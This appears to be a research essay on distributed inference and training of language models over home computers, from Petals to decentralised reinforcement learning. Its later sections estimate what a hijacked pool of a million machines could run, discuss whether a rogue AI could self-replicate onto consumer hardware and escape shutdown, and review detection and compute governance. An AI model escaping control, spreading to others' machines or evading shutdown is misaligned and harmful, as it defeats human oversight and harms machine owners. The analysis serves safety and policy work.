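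Speculative decoding speeds up a single answer. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, as it would process a prompt. If each pass yields three tokens on average, a chain of machines that takes 2 seconds per pass produces 1.5 tokens per second instead of 0.5. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to a model split between a user's device and one cloud server, where there are far fewer network hops to save.

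### Petals and its successors

Petals was the first system to run very large language models on scattered machines in this way. The user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers, and keeps that chain for the session (*Petals*, 2022). Borzunov and colleagues tested it with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM would have needed 44 RTX 3070s, which are common gaming cards with 8 GB of memory each, so they stored it at 8 bits to halve the memory.

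| Model and hardware | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 3 A100s in one server | negligible | 2.46 |
| BLOOM, 3 servers with one A100 each | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| The same | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, 10 servers with one RTX 3090 each, 10 users | under 5 ms | 1.05 |
| The same | 100 ms | 0.34 |
| BLOOM, 14 servers in Europe and North America | real internet | 0.83 |
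| Llama 2 70B, 3 servers with one T4 each | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| The same | 100 ms | 1.57 |

The results agree with the calculation above. With three servers, a token makes four one-way trips, including the first from the user and the last back. At 50 milliseconds each, these trips should add 0.2 seconds, and the measured speeds for both BLOOM and Llama 2 imply that delay. Cutting the bandwidth from a gigabit to 100 megabits per second slowed the three A100 servers by only 3%.

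The test on fourteen servers is the closest of these to volunteer computing, though not very close. The servers belonged to individuals and university laboratories and had connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second, and six of the fourteen graphics cards were professional models. Four servers were behind firewalls and needed a relay. BOINC avoids that problem because its hosts only contact a central server, whereas the machines in a chain have to reach each other.

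The group's fourteen servers on two continents generated 0.83 tokens per second, more than four times the theoretical maximum for offloading on one computer with enough ordinary memory. They had almost no advantage in reading large batches of text, processing 179 tokens per second where offloading would have processed 170.

Later systems have improved on Petals, mainly by choosing better chains. Tong and colleagues criticise Petals for planning greedily, so the slowest participants often determine its speed. Parallax keeps each chain within one region and uses as few machines as possible. It was tested on volunteers' machines with models of up to tens of billions of parameters. Compared with earlier decentralised systems, it cut delays by a factor of 1.66 on average and raised throughput by a factor of 1.58. If BLOOM's 0.83 tokens per second improved by a factor of 1.66, it would reach about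 1.4. The links that Tong and colleagues describe as very slow carry hundreds of megabytes per second, dozens of times what a home connection can upload.

BloomBee, the system in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), compresses the messages between machines and adds speculative decoding. It raised throughput by up to 1.76 times over Petals and another system, Helix. Its developers expect latency over the internet to stay high, so they aim at offline work, which needs high total output but can tolerate slow individual answers. That is a sensible choice, and it returns split models to high-throughput computing.

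Other researchers are trying weaker hardware. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) divides models among PCs that have only Intel's built-in graphics. Its developers did not compare their system with Petals or Parallax, which run on NVIDIA cards, because the different hardware would have obscured differences in software. The gains these projects report are hard to rank for the same reason.

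### When a host drops out

When a machine leaves a chain, its part of the cache is lost. The simplest remedy is to start the answer again, which works only if failures are rare. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four GPUs and made each transfer fail with a set probability. A 1,024-token answer involves 4,096 transfers. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of finishing without a failure is below 2%.

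In their solution, the user's computer keeps a second record of everything it has sent to each stage. If a server disappears, the user's computer finds another that holds the same layers and sends it the stored inputs, which the new server uses to rebuild the lost cache in one pass. The other servers keep their caches. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second for 1,024 tokens.

| Transfers that fail | Restart the answer | Reprocess all earlier tokens at each step | Petals |
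|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | not finished in an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

The GPUs were all in one computer, so these speeds leave out internet delays, but the comparison between the methods is sound. If each host in the 50-card chain has a 1% chance of leaving in an hour, at least one host would leave during about a quarter of 33-minute answers. Resending 1,000 tokens to a replacement takes about three seconds on a 68-megabit connection, and resending 100,000 would take nearly five minutes.

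Recovery also depends on having a replacement server with the right layers already in memory, because downloading 10 GB takes about 40 minutes at the worldwide median speed. Petals therefore needs several servers for every part of the model, and its servers periodically check whether to switch to layers that too few servers are hosting. Keeping two copies of each part would double the number of cards needed from 50 to 100.

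### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Scattered machines can also contribute to training by running a model. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the trainers adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, so the machines that do it don't have to exchange gradients with each other.

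Writing the attempts is also a large share of the work. Epoch AI explains that calculating the updates takes twice as many operations as a forward pass through the same text, but that writing the attempts takes more GPU time because memory speed limits it. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines writing the attempts can use parameters that are 2 to 5 updates old, so they keep working while a new version is on its way.

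Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised run of this kind in Epoch AI's December 2025 survey. More than 800 nodes generated attempts to improve QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, while separate machines trained it. The trainers discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because such a group doesn't show what to change. This meant generating more attempts, and the generating nodes ended up using four times as much computing as the training nodes.

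The 800 nodes may not have been like home computers. At two bytes per parameter, QwQ-32B takes up about 66 GB, more than twice the memory of the largest gaming card. Every update produces a new 66 GB file, which a home computer would need 4.3 hours to download at the worldwide median speed. For home computers to stay within five updates of the latest version, the trainers could update the model no more than about once every 52 minutes. Storing the model at 4 bits per parameter would cut the download to about an hour and let the model fit on a 24 GB card, but it could make the attempts worse.

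False results are a problem here as they were for BOINC, but plain replication doesn't work well. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so two honest hosts will produce different answers. Even with the same random choices, small rounding differences between graphics cards can change one word and everything after it. For problems with a definite answer, such as mathematics or code that has to pass tests, the trainers can score the answers themselves, though a cheat could still save computation by using a smaller model.

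Prime Intellect's method for catching this, TOPLOC, has each machine send a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results along with the text. A trusted machine then runs the text through the model and compares fingerprints, with some tolerance for rounding. It can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill, so checking an answer is much faster than generating it. BOINC projects could rarely check results with so little computation.

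Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 used scattered machines to generate training data for other models. It used pipeline parallelism to divide the model among machines, so the model could be too large for some contributors to run alone. The chains of machines were slow, but this did little harm because nobody needs any particular piece of training data quickly.

The company ran its next large project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralised runs. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that a developer with access to a cluster would rather use it.

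### Which tasks can wait

Scattered machines are suited to large numbers of tasks that don't depend on each other. A pool of home computers could translate or classify millions of documents, write practice problems, or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. A small model on each graphics card is enough for much of this work. If a task needs a larger model, a chain of machines can run it slowly, with much lower output per card.

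Conversation needs more than one token per second, which a single card can produce and a 50-card chain can't. Work by AI agents is more demanding, because the model has to process the result of each action before generating the next. Suppose a programming task takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each. A single card producing 50 tokens per second finishes in 33 minutes. A chain producing one token every two seconds takes more than two days, and adding a thousand more chains would not shorten that.

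Many attempts by small models can sometimes replace one attempt by a large one. If a small model solves a problem 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a solution. But there has to be a way to recognise the right answer, such as running tests on a program. And if the small model can't solve the problem at all, adding more home computers doesn't help.

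## What changes when the machines are hijacked

Volunteer projects measured what home computers deliver when their owners cooperate. A hijacker gets the same processors and connections without the owners' help, so each machine would probably deliver less. But a hijacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to join, and so could end up with many more machines.

### What the owners contributed

The volunteers' computers were better than average. Anderson describes the 700,000 devices of 2018 as mainly modern, high-end machines. A random sample of home computers would include many cheap laptops without a separate graphics card. Import AI (2025) raises the same problem for malicious software that relies on a language model stored on the victim's machine, since most computers have neither a model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

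Volunteers also looked after the machines. They left them switched on and could install a newer graphics driver if a project needed one. BOINC also lets volunteers build their own versions of a project's program. SETI@home later adopted many of the faster versions its volunteers made for particular graphics cards and processors. A thief would face the same variety of hardware without this help.

Heat and fan noise drove some people away from BOINC even though they had chosen to run it. An owner who never agreed to run a program has more reason to look for the cause, so a hidden program could use only part of the machine's speed. Memory is a further limit, because a 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 6 GB of an 8 GB card's memory, which the owner's games also need.

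Volunteers left independently, but hijacked machines can disappear together when an antivirus update detects the program. Replicating a job on two hosts gives little protection against this, because both may drop out on the same night.

A hijacker also has to replace the machines that drop out. If machines stay for an average of L days, a pool of N machines needs N/L new ones each day. At SETI@home's average of 213 days, a pool of one million would need about 4,700 a day. If the average fell to 20 days, the pool would need 50,000 a day.

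BOINC hosts depend on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. If investigators found and seized a thief's server, the hosts would finish their queues and stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes networks in which the machines coordinate among themselves, but it found no training system that had fully achieved this. A model that fits on one graphics card can generate text without contacting other machines, so a pool of such machines needs a server only to hand out work and collect results.

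Finally, the model's parameters, or weights, would sit on computers that other people control. This doesn't matter to the thief if the model is already public. If it is secret, anyone who finds the program can copy the model and study its abilities and weaknesses. An investigator could also leave the program running and return false answers. The thief could check every answer by repeating each task on another machine, but this would cut the pool's output by at least half.

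### What the volunteer record understates

Volunteers supplied only a tiny share of the world's 2 billion personal computers. Anderson attributes this largely to a lack of publicity, which doesn't limit hijacking. One percent of those computers would be 20 million machines, nearly 30 times as many as the volunteers supplied. Whether anyone could hijack that many and keep control of them depends on computer security, which can't be judged from the history of volunteer computing.

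Hardware has also improved since Folding@home's peak in 2020, and so have the models that fit on one gaming card. Epoch AI found that these models are only months behind the leading ones. A pool of fixed size can therefore become more useful each year just by running newer models.

Folding@home ran short of work in 2020 because scientists had to prepare each new simulation. AI agents choose their own next steps, so a pool of machines running them could stay busy with much less preparation.

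Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power consumer graphics cards could supply, and Kryś and colleagues call for one. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips doesn't help, because it counts NVIDIA's flagship AI chips but not its gaming cards.

### One million machines

Suppose someone controls one million home computers, about as many devices as Folding@home reached during the pandemic. This is a convenient size for the calculation, not a forecast. The output depends on the share of machines with a usable graphics card (g), the hours per day they are available (h) and the share of the card's speed that the program can use (u). The number of cards working full-time that would deliver the same output is

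1,000,000 × g × (h/24) × u.

The high case uses the 60% availability that Anderson gives for volunteers' computers. The other values are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range. A usable card has at least 8 GB of memory and, at full speed, generates 50 tokens per second from a model of 8 billion parameters. That speed is plausible because Intelligibberish (2026), a website that compares open models, lists 47 to 51 tokens per second for a larger mixture-of-experts model on a 16 GB card. The calculation also assumes that each card delivers 20 teraFLOPS for AI arithmetic, about a quarter of what the average node in Pluralis-8B delivered.

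| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with a usable card | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Hours available per day | 4 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Share of the card's speed used | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Equivalent full-time cards | 830 | 12,500 | 168,000 |
| Tokens per second | 42,000 | 625,000 | 8.4 million |
| Arithmetic | 0.017 exaFLOPS | 0.25 exaFLOPS | 3.4 exaFLOPS |

The high result is 200 times the low one, with the same number of machines. A million computers running at 50 tokens per second each would produce 50 million tokens per second, and the middle case is about 1% of that.

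In the middle case, the pool would produce 54 billion tokens a day. A programming task of 200 steps with 500 tokens each takes 100,000 tokens, so the pool could attempt about 540,000 such tasks a day, assuming that reading the results of each step takes no time. At 12.5 tokens per second, each machine would need about 2.2 hours per task. The pool could attempt 36,000 tasks a day in the low case and about 7 million in the high case, though the number that succeed would depend on the small model's ability.

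*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, estimates that a highly active agent could generate 5 million tokens a day. The middle pool could support about 11,000 agents at that rate, but each would need 14 machines, so in practice the pool would run a larger number of slower agents.

A data centre could produce the same amount of text with far less hardware. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro example, one batch of 64 requests produced 2,560 tokens per second. About 240 such batches would match the middle pool's output, and the text would come from a much larger model.

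The pool would run a trillion-parameter model badly. If each machine is available for one eight-hour stretch a day, a chain of 50 would lose one about every ten minutes. A 1,000-token answer would take around 38 minutes even from a mixture-of-experts model, so the chain would have to recover about four times before finishing it.

Training suffers more. Pluralis-8B required at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a fast connection. In the high case, suppose 5% of the 350,000 usable cards have 24 GB, which is close to the July figure for Steam users. If one in ten of the computers with those cards meets the other requirements, 1,750 machines remain. If they are switched off every night, each spends about seven of its 14.4 hours a day catching up with the current model. At 80% of the average speed in Pluralis-8B, they would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days.

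That is less than Covenant-72B used, and about 1/8,000 of what a frontier data centre could perform in the same period. In the middle case, each machine would have one useful hour a day, and the total would fall to about 6 × 10^21. Even these figures assume a stable core of machines to do the averaging, a core that Pluralis provided itself.

### Whether a rogue AI could live on home computers

A rogue AI is one operating outside anyone's control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that the hardware such a system needs is becoming ordinary. Two models it discusses, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, run on a single data-centre GPU. Both are below 40 billion parameters, which Epoch AI takes as the size limit for models on a consumer card like the RTX 5090. According to the paper, containment will become much harder once self-replication works on consumer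 hardware.

Consumer hardware varies widely, however, and few home computers have a card like the RTX 5090. Quantized to 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model would just fit on a 16 GB card, but not on the 8 GB and 12 GB cards that many gamers have.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, is more worried. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that the world is approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Other experts in the article urge calm because they think the test environments were too easy and the models Palisade tested would be unlikely to replicate in the real world. Their objection is about whether a model could break into other computers, not whether it could run on them, and it would weaken as models got better at breaking in.

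A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that a frontier system needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more for mixture-of-experts models. A software engineer they interviewed called models that run on computers costing less than $5,000 "really not that smart". Several interviewees therefore expected a rogue agent to act through a local machine but do its reasoning in the cloud, where a provider could cut it off.

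The first point is stronger than the second. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* itself accepts that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. The engineer's remark is one person's impression, and it fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding of a 6-to-12-month lag.

The same engineer said that the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to push advanced AI further towards the cloud. High prices would slow the growth of a pool of hijacked machines, but they don't affect the machines people already own.

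Much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of a rogue AI. One is a particular frontier model that has escaped. Home computers could store its weights but could run it only very slowly. The other is any model capable enough to spread and cause harm. Such a model may fit on one good graphics card, and its copies could work independently.

For the second kind of AI, it also matters whether a fixed level of ability is enough. If it is, models that fit on home computers will eventually reach that level, or already have. But if a rogue AI has to outwit defenders who use the newest models, it would always be some months behind them and have much less computing power. Published hardware measurements can't settle which case is closer to the truth.

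### What this means for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10^26. Such rules are easiest to enforce while training on this scale stays in large data centres.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil says training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even if they spread it over many sites, so governments have few companies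 to watch.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute simulated a developer who buys many small clusters, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, and links them by 100-megabit internet connections. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25, and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

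Better methods partly explain why the simulator's results differ from the views of Transformer's experts. After Covenant-72B, Rahman raised the simulator's standard compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. But the larger simulated runs use up to 250 times as many copies of the model as the experiments they are based on. The $3.8 billion run would also produce a model only as good as one from a well-designed centralised run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

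Rahman's result concerns a rich developer who hides purchased equipment, so it doesn't make training on hijacked home computers more realistic. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of GPU memory, as much as 160 cards with 8 GB each, and they sit next to each other and run all day.

His recommendations also depend on that. He favours a register of AI chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and mandatory registration for clusters that exceed a limit on either computing power or memory. A developer who buys thousands of chips and hires people to run them leaves invoices and potential witnesses, but a thief who uses other people's gaming computers buys no chips, and each machine is far below any proposed limit, so these measures would miss a hijacked pool. The gap matters little for frontier training, which the pool couldn't do, but it matters for running models.

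Limits on training compute don't cover that use well either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that using more compute at inference can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that could do harm.

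Kryś and colleagues worry about losing what they call "shutdownability". Running an open-weight model on a large scale normally takes data centres, which governments can order to shut down. A fully decentralised network would have no central site to close. The middle case partly supports this concern, because it produces billions of tokens a day without a data centre, though only from small models. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain useful, because decentralised training changes where the computing happens but doesn't reduce how much a model needs.

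Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching network traffic to the companies that run frontier models, because any agent that relies on such a model has to connect to one of them. This wouldn't reveal a model that runs entirely on a victim's computer. In that case, they note, the only outside evidence may be a report from someone who has dealt with the agent, and no government or company has committed to investigating such reports.
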